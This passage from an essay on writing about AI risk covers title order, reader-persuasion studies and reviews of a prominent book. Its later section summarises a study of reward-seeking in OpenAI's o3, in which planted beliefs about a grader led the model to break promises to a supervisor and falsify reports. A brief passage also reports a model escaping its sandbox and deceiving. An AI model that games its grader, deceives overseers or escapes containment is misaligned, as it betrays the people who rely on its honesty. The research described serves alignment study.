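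AI systems can also make titles more declarative. Sebo, Nie and Wang (2026), in *How ChatGPT writes scientific titles in medical research*, gave ChatGPT-4.0 the abstracts of 50 medical papers from the year 2000 and asked it to write a title for each. The new titles were longer, with a median of 16 words instead of 12.5, and emphasized outcomes more often. One original title was "Variation and trends in incidence of childhood diabetes in Europe". ChatGPT's version stated the finding by beginning with "Rising incidence". It also narrowed the claim by adding the type of diabetes, the source of the data and the years. Another original title named only the topic, the prevalence of fatty liver disease in Northern Italy and its risk factors. ChatGPT's version stated that the disease was more closely linked to obesity than to alcohol, but it left out Northern Italy, so a reader could take a regional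 result for a general one. Many of ChatGPT's other titles stayed descriptive and mainly added the study's design. The researchers didn't test how readers responded to the titles.

Shinohara's doctors could discount an overstated conclusion because the main results were a few lines above it. People who read only an AI summary may not see those results. A writer can't control the summary, but can put the exact conclusion and its most important limit in the same sentence, such as "On the two nights we checked, the old freezer seemed to account for most of the extra electricity". A system that copies the sentence will copy the limit too. Researchers could test whether this works by having AI systems summarize papers with and without such a sentence, then asking people who read the summaries how far they think the findings apply.

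## How readers respond to arguments about AI risk

A doctor who reads an abstract about a new drug already knows what a drug trial is and can check the conclusion against a few numbers. Readers face more difficulties with arguments about AI risk. These arguments often depend on unfamiliar concepts, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would have reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Their conclusions can be as extreme as human extinction. Some of the most important readers, such as AI researchers and politicians, have also taken public positions they would find awkward to give up.

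These arguments also tend to be long chains of inference. A reader might break one into four steps and estimate how probable each is if the earlier ones are true. The figures are invented:

| Step | Before reading | After reading |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems become more capable than people | 90% | 90% |
| Their goals conflict with ours | 50% | 50% |
| They try to gain resources and avoid shutdown | 20% | 60% |
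| People fail to stop them | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 4.5% | 13.5% |

Learning about instrumental convergence made this reader 40 percentage points more confident in the third step but only 9 points more confident in the conclusion. A researcher who asked only about the overall danger might think the explanation had hardly worked.

### Claims with little argument behind them

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to see five headlines with short introductory texts or, in the control group, no headlines. Some people saw only items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others saw items about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits.

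The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points in the two experiments that used a five-point scale. The increase was 0.31 points in the third experiment, which used a ten-point scale, but this was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. People stayed more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

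The readers saw a headline with a line or two of text, which is close to what people see when they scroll past a claim-first post. On average, they moved slightly towards the claim, though some may have moved away from it. We also can't tell how far they should have moved, since they saw so little of the evidence.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no argument for this conclusion. In a survey described in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with it. Among those who disagreed, the most common reason was that other problems mattered more, while 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 5% said AI couldn't cause harm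 because it was not sentient, sophisticated or autonomous.

The claim depends partly on whether AI is autonomous, but not on whether it is sentient. An AI system could resist shutdown because shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, even if it felt nothing. The people who mentioned sentience may have been responding to a story they knew from films. An opening that explained instrumental convergence might answer that objection before readers thought of it, but would do little to persuade the larger group who had other priorities.

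### Wording, authority and counterarguments

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' views. Their 815 American participants each read seven or eight pages of articles and had to pass a comprehension test. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to participants' views on most questions.

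Another 97 participants read unedited extracts warning of severe dangers from AI. Afterwards they took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the answers about society and about 37 for the answers about testing. A Bayes factor here is how many times as probable the answers were if views had changed as if they hadn't. These figures are evidence that people's answers changed, but they don't measure how large the change was or whether it was justified.

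The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to most arguments about alignment. A text can therefore make people gloomier about AI in general without clearly moving them on the particular claim. However, the study asked different questions about losing control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect. The researchers also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers, so some may have changed their ratings because they guessed the study's purpose.

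A less formal poll suggests that more agreement can be a misleading measure here too. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of polling with about 570 Americans. Each person estimated the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, then gave a new estimate. In the main round, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest gave the same answer. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

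The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates for extinction, while participants had started with an average of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who started at 24% had a good reason to lower their estimate, so the result doesn't necessarily show distrust of experts.

One of the eleven arguments was a control, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It had the third-worst effect on estimates, as it should have, but people rated it the third most compelling, so ratings of compellingness alone would have been misleading. People may have rated how believable the claim was without considering its relevance to extinction.

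Some rounds also listed counterarguments beneath each argument. In those rounds, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them, whereas estimates rose overall in the rounds without counterarguments. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy", and the rounds were not a randomized comparison. But the pattern fits the earlier finding that messages tend to persuade less when they raise objections without answering them. The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response.

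Appeals to authority also had limited success in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Participants in these focus groups used a dial to record their reactions while a message played. In the first round, in July 2026, they heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

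Before the second round in August, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", a closed environment for testing, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the incident and reports that the account had a sizable persuasive effect. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

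The incident is relevant evidence, because an escape is more likely if advanced systems are hard to control. But a frightening story might also move people further than it should. The rounds can't separate these explanations, or show how much of the difference came from the incident, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction.

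Engagious recommends starting with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the incident, and only then raising future catastrophes, which is roughly an evidence-first order. But the groups didn't hear the same material in a different order, so the consultancy's success can't be credited to the order. A comment under *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* proposed comparing arguments that go from claim to data to example with arguments in the reverse order, but none of these experiments did so.

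### Lasting beliefs and later actions

In an older experiment, reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, the blogger Scott Alexander assigned readers one of five online essays based on the last digit of their birth date. Four essays argued that AI was risky, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a control. Concern about AI risk rose by an average of about half a point on a ten-point scale, and about two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. About 3,600 people took the first survey, and 2,347 returned for the second.

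One essay was written as answers to a list of questions, another had an academic style, and a third came from a popular explanatory website. Their effects did not differ significantly. The essays also differed in length and content, so we can't tell from this comparison whether order matters. The result suggests that writers shouldn't expect large gains from changing the format alone, at least with readers who already enjoy long blog posts.

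A writer who answers a crude objection early to prevent pattern-matching can lose readers who would never have raised it. In one essay, Lyle Cantor described an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips, and suggested that readers would expect such an intelligent system to realize that paperclips were a poor use of the world's resources. One reader, who had grown up on science fiction and expected no such thing, commented that they had stopped there, annoyed at having this objection attributed to them. Cantor replied that the essay was written on the assumption that most readers would object in this way, and conceded that this might have made it less persuasive.

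The same reader disliked Cantor's academic habit of announcing what was coming instead of saying it. Cantor defended it as a way to make assumptions clear. If a writer says at the start that an essay will assume an intelligent system can have any goal, readers know that the conclusion depends on that assumption. A writer can explain this part of the argument's structure early without stating the conclusion.

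People may change their beliefs without acting differently. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment in which about half of 993 people received information that AI tools could erode quantitative skills. This group's beliefs ended up 0.43 standard deviations more pessimistic than the control group's, but its demand for AI tools was virtually unchanged. The information also increased support for collective restrictions. Perhaps some parents would accept a rule for everyone but didn't want their own child to be the only one without the tools.

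Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, while those about existential risk came last overall.

This method only ranks messages, so a message could convince nearly everyone and still finish last if the others did slightly better. More importantly for a research writer, the messages support different conclusions. Evidence that AI threatens jobs may get more signatures, but it can't replace an argument about how probable human extinction is.

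### Experts who don't know the concepts

If unfamiliar concepts keep readers from following the argument, people who know the concepts should be more concerned about AI risk. Field (2025) found some evidence of this in a survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Only 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

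Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to agree that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI (r = −0.23). Similarly, 41% of those less familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it at least fairly well.

Field suggests that some skepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it, and *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites the survey as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to key safety considerations. But teaching the concepts might not change minds. Causation could run the other way, because people who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it. Alexander made the same point about Slate Star Codex readers, among whom those who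 knew little about AI risk also thought it less important (r = 0.47 between knowledge and importance).

A person's job could also explain both their familiarity with instrumental convergence and their concern about risk. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom he had recruited from a single fellowship. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Suppose the safety researchers also scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity, which Field scored from 0 to 4, and that familiarity was unrelated to concern among the other respondents. By a rough calculation, the correlation in the whole sample would still be about −0.2, so this small group could have produced most of the link.

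People can accept an idea without knowing its name. In Field's data, 51% of the experts agreed that self-preservation and control drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence". Opening with the concept would give these readers a useful name for something they already believe.

The survey also included a small randomized experiment. Participants read one of four passages, including a summary of alignment fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. A news article that didn't mention existential risk was the control. Views shifted slightly towards concern, but not by a statistically significant amount.

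Only 87 people completed enough of the experiment to be counted, or about 22 per passage. By a rough calculation, an experiment with groups that small could reliably detect only differences of about d = 0.85 or larger, far above most effects of a short text. The passages also presented arguments and scenarios rather than teaching the concepts. The experiment therefore leaves open whether teaching instrumental convergence would have changed anyone's mind. To find out, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to learn about either instrumental convergence or an unrelated concept, then give everyone the same argument.

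One response looks like pattern-matching by an expert. A participant objected to a passage's forecast of rapid improvements because it resembled the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, then criticized the idea that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would be as intelligent as a person. The comparison may have been fair, but the criticism applies to Kurzweil's argument and doesn't show that the new forecast was wrong.

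### Newcomers and veterans

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about AI that he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments and questions to him. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report the answers of 89 people who took a survey both before and after. On average, their estimates of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

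| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

We would expect this if everyone updated well, because newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and experts had already taken them into account. But we would also expect it if newcomers were easier to persuade with any argument, good or bad. The study had no control group and presented only one case for the claim. People may also have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous.

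In Field's survey, people who knew more about the subject gave higher estimates, but this was not reliably true of the audience before the talk. One likely reason is that the talk's title attracted people who were already worried, so few in the audience both knew little about AI risk and were unworried about it. The audience's median estimate before the talk was 50%, while AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5%, although the questions and dates differed.

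Gates' *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* describes a pilot study, run with Collin Burns around 2022, in which 28 machine-learning researchers rated introductory materials on AI safety. They preferred technical materials aimed at their own field to more philosophical ones. An essay with a claim as its title, "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns", tied for second in Gates' ranking with a talk that has a descriptive title, "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI". These preferences may indicate which texts the researchers would finish, but they don't show which ones would change their minds.

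Field used transcripts of Gates' interviews with AI researchers to write the statements in his survey. The experts he surveyed found Russell's essay the most convincing of the four, though it had finished in the middle of Gates' ranking.

Even long discussions may not lead experts to agree about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 forecasters and specialists worked together to find out why they disagreed about the danger. The project ran in April and May 2023, according to the institute's full report. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. To reach 20%, the skeptics would have needed evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200:1.

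Some participants may have barely changed their views because they had already heard the other side's best arguments, not because they were stubborn. The project followed a 2022 tournament on the same kinds of questions, and hearing an argument a second time adds little evidence. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a journal version, presents the project as an exploration of the limits of collaboration between opposing sides. If weeks of discussion changed people's views so little, moving an essay's conclusion from the first paragraph to the last is unlikely to have much effect on readers who know the debate well.

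### A book whose title is its conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a prominent example of a claim title. According to Wikipedia, the American subtitle is "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All", which restates the conclusion. The British subtitle, "The Case Against Superintelligent AI", gives only the authors' position.

People who favor directness have good reasons to defend the book's title. If the authors believe that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone, a milder title would misreport their view. In an endorsement quoted in thezvi's *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, Richard Korzekwa, who helped with the book's launch, called the title "pretty intense" and said it conveyed a lot of confidence. Another reaction in that collection credited the authors with not shying away from an unfashionable conclusion.

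Bluntness has also worked for some campaigners. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that the group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 backed its campaign, which covers extinction risk and superintelligence. Others had advised the group to focus on current issues. The directness didn't drive most of the lawmakers away, but we don't know how many would have signed up after a gentler briefing, and lawmakers can support the campaign without thinking the risk is high.

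Trippenbach and colleagues think the book's title may fail with the public. They cite research suggesting that people become defensive when reminded of death, and predict that many will notice the title and then dismiss it. They didn't test this prediction, since their study of 18 messages neither included the title nor measured defensiveness.

Another criticism, from the sympathetic review *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, is about accuracy. The reviewer complains that the book often states a qualified thesis, that everyone dies if anyone builds such a system "with techniques like those available today", but frequently states or implies the thesis without that qualification. The reviewer has some sympathy for the qualified version but thinks the steps from it to the unqualified one are dubious. If readers remember claims better than the reasons for them, they will probably remember the unqualified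 version on the cover.

The title is also conditional, which a hurried reader could miss. A reader can therefore accept more of the book's argument and end up with a lower p(doom). Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone if companies built it with current methods, and a 25% chance that they will build it that way. The probability of that disaster is 20%. If the book persuades this person to raise the first figure to 90%, the probability rises to 22.5%. If it also persuades them that governments will now step in, and they lower the second figure to 20%, the probability falls to 18%.

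A critical essay, *Against "If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies"*, notes that the book's title is its thesis. It jokes about writing a rebuttal with a long, hedged title that calls deaths unlikely but predicts serious problems that countries should tackle together. The author guesses that editors would like that title less. Hedged claims do make clumsy titles, which helps confident writers sell books whether or not they are right. But the joke title contradicts the book's claim rather than hedging it.

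Wei Dai feared that readers would react to a title without engaging with the argument, but several reviewers did engage. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* contradicts the book's title in its own, but it also argues that complex systems can be robust and correct themselves without anyone fully understanding them, and that a superintelligent system would have to gather data by interacting with the real world.

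Other reviewers complained about the book's explanations. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found examples that didn't quite make sense and premises that weren't fully explained. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called the argument vague and abstract. The reviewer had hoped to learn in detail how AI systems work and why current safety efforts might fail. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but called it a chore to read. These readers knew the conclusion from the cover but still felt they lacked the ideas needed to assess it. A concept title wouldn't have solved that unless the book had also explained the concepts better.

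However, reviewers are a poor sample for judging the title's effect because they had agreed to read the book. People who dismissed it as alarmism after seeing the cover left no review.

Readers can also misunderstand critics. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill says the reply misinterprets his criticism of the book. He concedes that he worded one sentence poorly, and has some sympathy for the complaint that his tone was wrong, since many people wouldn't know his broader views. He adds that having the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable. Readers who mistook his criticism of the book for a defense of the AI companies would have made the kind of mistake Wei Dai feared.

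### A title with a date in it

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI might surpass human abilities within a few years. Many readers will take the title as a forecast, although it only names a year. The authors offered one plausible course of events, and some of them expected the decisive advances to come later. The year makes the title memorable and encourages people to check it against what happens. But someone who knows only the title could decide at the end of 2027 that the authors had been wrong, even if they had given later dates a high probability.

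Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *AI 2027* won media attention, but doubt that the attention leads to public action. They argue that people tend to underestimate exponential growth and so find the scenario unrealistic. They didn't test this explanation on readers of the scenario.

A critic who writes as titotal responded with *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. This title is in one way more careful than the one titotal was answering, since it mentions only the models behind the dates. But the word "bad" gives the verdict before the reasons, and admirers of the scenario may start preparing a defense as soon as they see it. Titotal could fairly reply that the models' faults were the main finding, and that a neutral title would have hidden it.

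A concept-first title could have named one of the assumptions titotal criticized, that AI progress will be faster than exponential. Readers would then have known what to look for in the models before learning what titotal thought of them. But readers who didn't know what "faster than exponential" implies for a forecast wouldn't have understood the title, and fewer of them might have opened the critique.

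## One alignment finding written in four orders

Titles such as *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are hard to compare because each sums up a different argument. The effect of order is easier to see when the finding stays the same. This section uses a finding from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

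### What the researchers found

Companies improve language models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader scores the results. Training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they want, but it may instead learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. In one test, a version of OpenAI's o3 model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text described a grader that rewarded even ones.

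Usually the grader rewards what the developers want, so a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares their aims. To tell the two apart, researchers have to make the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Stating this in the prompt is unreliable, because the model may recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained the model further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbooks that presented this difference as fact.

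They made two copies of each model. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped. They needed this conflict because a model that learned only what the grader rewarded might infer that the developers wanted it too. The documents described each party's preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the model couldn't imitate an example.

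Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish a task. The researchers ran this test on versions of o3 saved early and late in its reinforcement learning:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
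| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap measures how far the model's behavior favors the grader over the leadership. It also grew on a second honesty test, which involved falsifying reports to regulators.

The researchers used the same method on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew over four saved versions, while gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the growth was clear on two of the four main tests but mixed on the other two.

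The method also did fairly well when the researchers knew what answer to expect. For example, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained one model in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tasks. On one style choice, that model's average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The main limitation is that all the evidence of growth comes from one training run of one family of models. The saved versions also had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the public version of o3. Most of the tests were short programming tasks. The extra training may also have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't check.

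### Four ways to open

These titles and openings are illustrations, not the researchers' own:

| Order | Title | Opening |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-first | "Training made an AI model's honesty depend on its grader" | "Late in training, OpenAI's o3 broke a promise 87% of the time if it believed its grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%." |
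| Concept-first | "Reward-seeking, and how to detect it" | "A reward-seeking model does whatever it believes its grader rewards, even if its developers want something else. When the two agree, it behaves just like a model that shares the developers' aims, so how could we tell them apart?" |
| Evidence-first | "An experiment with two versions of o3" | "We made two copies of an early version of OpenAI's o3 and two of a late one. We trained one of each pair on documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task, and the other on documents about a grader that rewards honesty." |
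| Implicit conclusion | "What o3 did with a promise" | "A language model promised its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needed the tool to finish its task. We gave it this choice about 300 times under each set of beliefs." |

The evidence-first text would end with the conclusion that the late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. The implicit-conclusion text would stop after the four percentages.

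The claim title leaves out that the finding comes from one model from one training run, without safety training, and that the researchers had planted the model's beliefs. It could also mislead readers into thinking that training made the model less honest in general. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke fewer promises than the early version did (9% against 24%). When it held the opposite belief, its rate was 87%, close to what it had been before the model saw any of the documents.

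Readers who stop after the concept-first opening learn what reward-seeking is, but not whether any model does it. Some may assume that models do, since the behavior has a name. For those who read on, the concept could also narrow what they look for in the results. For instance, they may never think that the gap might have grown because later versions were better at absorbing the documents, an explanation the paper rejects.

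The evidence-first version gives the procedure before any reason for it. Readers may object that the researchers taught the model to break promises, and stop reading before they learn why that objection is probably wrong. The implicit version has the same problem, and its four percentages also fit several conclusions. One reader might decide that the late version was more dishonest, and another that it was more impressionable.

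### How three readers might respond

Nobody has tested these versions on readers, so the predictions below are inferences from experiments on other material.

Newcomers would probably understand the concept-first version best, just as Bransford and Johnson's listeners understood more when they knew the topic beforehand. The o3 experiment is hard to understand without knowing why a model's beliefs about its grader matter. But the word "reward-seeking" gives newcomers little reason to click. The claim title would probably attract more of them because its words are more familiar, though some would imagine a model that enjoys rewards or wants to be paid.

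Someone who already rejects arguments about AI risk would probably start objecting as soon as they saw the claim title, as people did after forewarning. They might take the post for another story about lying machines and reply that the researchers had told the model to lie. The concept title might not prevent this, because anyone who follows the debate will recognize "reward-seeking" as a term used by people who worry about AI. The evidence-first version would probably get the fairest hearing, especially if it asked readers to judge the method before they saw the percentages. But this reader might also be the most likely to notice the mixed results on two of the tests. Even if they judged the evidence correctly, they should change their mind much more about o3 than about human extinction, which depends on many other steps.

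A specialist deciding whether to read the paper would probably prefer the claim-first version. They already know the concept and don't need it defined, but the percentages and the name of the model help them judge whether it is worth an hour. Many of the Japanese doctors in the trial of overstated abstracts also read the conclusion first.

One commenter had time only to skim the researchers' LessWrong post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, but still proposed several explanations for the result and pointed out that the versions had received no safety training. Another asked whether the method could measure sycophancy, so that reader may have been more interested in the method than in the finding. That is a reason to name the method in the title, as the researchers did.

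### What alignment writers advise

Alignment writers have shared plenty of advice relevant to these choices. Most of it is based on experience rather than experiments, and some of it conflicts.

The strongest case for explaining a concept first comes from inferential distance, which LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines as the number of steps or concepts a person needs before they can understand a point. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, argues that people underestimate this distance and go back one step in their explanations when they need to go back two or more. For instance, a biologist may tell people that evolution is the simplest explanation without realizing that simplicity impresses scientists much more than other people.

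Yudkowsky advises writers to start from what readers already accept and to justify each statement before relying on it. Otherwise, readers will think the writer is crazy, much like the reader who stops when trust in the author falls. He suggests this is because people evolved in small groups that shared all their background knowledge, where anyone who said something with no obvious support was a liar or an idiot. That history is speculative, but the advice doesn't depend on it. Taken literally, the advice rules out any title that makes a surprising claim, including the title of Yudkowsky's book with Soares.

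A short claim can also fail because readers wrongly think they have understood it. Sabien (2022) coined the word "sazen" for a summary that is accurate but makes full sense only to people who already know what it summarizes. Other people either don't understand it or fill the gaps with their own preconceptions. Sabien's example is "Duncan Sabien is a teacher and a writer", which leads strangers to imagine a typical teacher and writer, though Sabien is neither. "Training made an AI model's honesty depend on its grader" has the same weakness. A specialist can reconstruct most of the experiment from it, but a newcomer may picture a schoolteacher marking the model's work.

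Sabien found that warning people about this didn't help them work out the intended meaning, but did stop them from being too confident in a wrong one. A writer who uses a claim title might therefore add a sentence early on saying that "grader" and "honesty" have narrow meanings here, though Sabien's experience is the only evidence that this helps.

Alexander (2016), in *Nonfiction Writing Advice*, recommends concept handles for a different purpose, which is to let readers apply an idea to other problems after they finish the text. "Reward-seeking" is a good handle because someone who remembers it may ask whether the next model that passes a safety test is well behaved or only doing what it predicts the testers will reward.

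But a good name can also make readers focus on too narrow an idea. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who focus on reward-seeking overlook similar motives that are at least as plausible, and proposes a broader term to cover them. A name can also fit a concept without being enough to convey it to someone new. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only to protect some other goal, which few people would guess from the term.

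Claim titles can help the writer even if readers never see them. In *Prefer note titles with complete phrases to sharpen claims*, Matuschak describes giving private notes titles that make a strong claim, such as "Educational objectives often subvert themselves". This pushes Matuschak to support the claim in the note. If no sharp title comes to mind, the thinking is often unclear or the note covers several topics. Matuschak adds that questions also make good titles because they force the writer to identify the central issue.

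A researcher could use this method on a draft and publish under another title. For example, someone who tried "Training makes AI models dishonest" as the title of the o3 paper would look for support, find the 9%, and realize the title was wrong.

*The Bottom Line* (Yudkowsky, 2007) is about how a writer reaches a conclusion, although its title suggests advice about where to put one. In the essay, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and various signs hint at which. The owner of box B pays a clever arguer, who writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a page and then fills the space above with signs that favor box B. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs and works out a probability from them. Only the inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in the boxes, because the arguer wrote the conclusion the owner paid for.

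The clever arguer recites the signs first and the conclusion last, so presenting evidence first doesn't prove that a writer had an open mind. An honest researcher can also open with a conclusion they reached only after weighing the evidence. Yudkowsky meant the essay as a caution for one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss other people's arguments. A reply, *Against the Bottom Line*, adds that people usually reach a conclusion by intuition and only then look for reasons. On that account, the bias is most harmful when they check those reasons, because they stop too early if they like the conclusion. Writers can show how thoroughly they checked by describing what would have changed their conclusion, whichever order they use.

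Luke Muehlhauser's guide *Reasoning Transparency*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, comes closest to recommending a claim-first order. Muehlhauser advises writers to open with a summary of the main takeaways, then say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it, so that readers can decide how much to change their minds.

This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's warning that readers will think less of a writer who visibly gives an argument more weight than they can yet see a reason for. A writer who takes that warning too far might hide their confidence until the end. It would be more honest to state that confidence with a short reason: "We think this result is real, mainly because the gap grew only when the grader was involved."

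### Combining a concept and a claim

A writer doesn't have to choose a single order for the whole text. Here are three mixed forms of the same report, again as illustrations:

| Form | Title | First line of the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Concept title, claim in the abstract | "Measuring reward-seeking in language models" | "In one training run of OpenAI's o3, later versions sided more often with what they believed their grader rewarded." |
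| Question title | "Does more training make a model side with its grader?" | "In one run of OpenAI's o3 it did, on average across 14 coding tests." |
| Claim with confidence and scope | "In one training run, later versions of o3 sided more with their grader" | "We are fairly confident about this run, but we don't know how many others would show the same." |

The real paper has the first form. Its title names the concept and the method. The abstract defines reward-seeking, explains why it is hard to measure, and describes the method before giving the result. The sentence with the result also mentions that the versions had no safety training, so anyone who quotes the whole sentence will include that limit. People who see only the title learn nothing false, but they don't learn the result.

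A question title raises an issue without giving the answer. Alexander (2026), in *Half A Month Of Consolation Writing Advice*, suggests framing explainers as answers to a question, ideally one that an innocent child might ask out of curiosity. Alexander praises the post "When The Heck Did Hammurabi Actually Rule?", which opens with several sets of dates for the Babylonian king's reign and raises the question of why uncertain dates are so exact. In the experiments with news headlines, however, people remembered slightly less after a question than after an accurate statement. Answering the question in the first line of the summary might make up for that.

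The question also has to leave the disputed claim open. In the subtitle of *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research states that fitness-seeking is increasingly what misalignment looks like in practice, then asks "how should we respond?" That is a fair question for readers who accept the statement, but it skips the claim a skeptic disputes. A skeptic could answer no to "Does more training make a model side with its grader?"

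The scoped claim is the clumsiest of the three titles, but the safest for people who read only the title, because the experiment supports a narrow claim much better than a broad one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that reinforcement learning generally makes models more reward-seeking, and that this result is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Their odds should rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or about 56%. The same reader might be 90% confident that reinforcement learning made the model more reward-seeking in this run. If the title leaves out the scope, they may apply the 90% to the general claim.

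Small changes in wording can change how broad a claim is. The paper's abstract ends by concluding that reinforcement learning "can increase" reward-seeking, and one clear case is enough to support "can". A heading in the OpenAI post reads "The model increasingly sided with the grader over RL training", while the LessWrong version reads "Models increasingly side with the grader over RL training". The LessWrong heading turns a past finding about one model into a general claim about models, as AI summaries tend to do. Someone who reads only the headings there would come away with a broader belief than the evidence supports.

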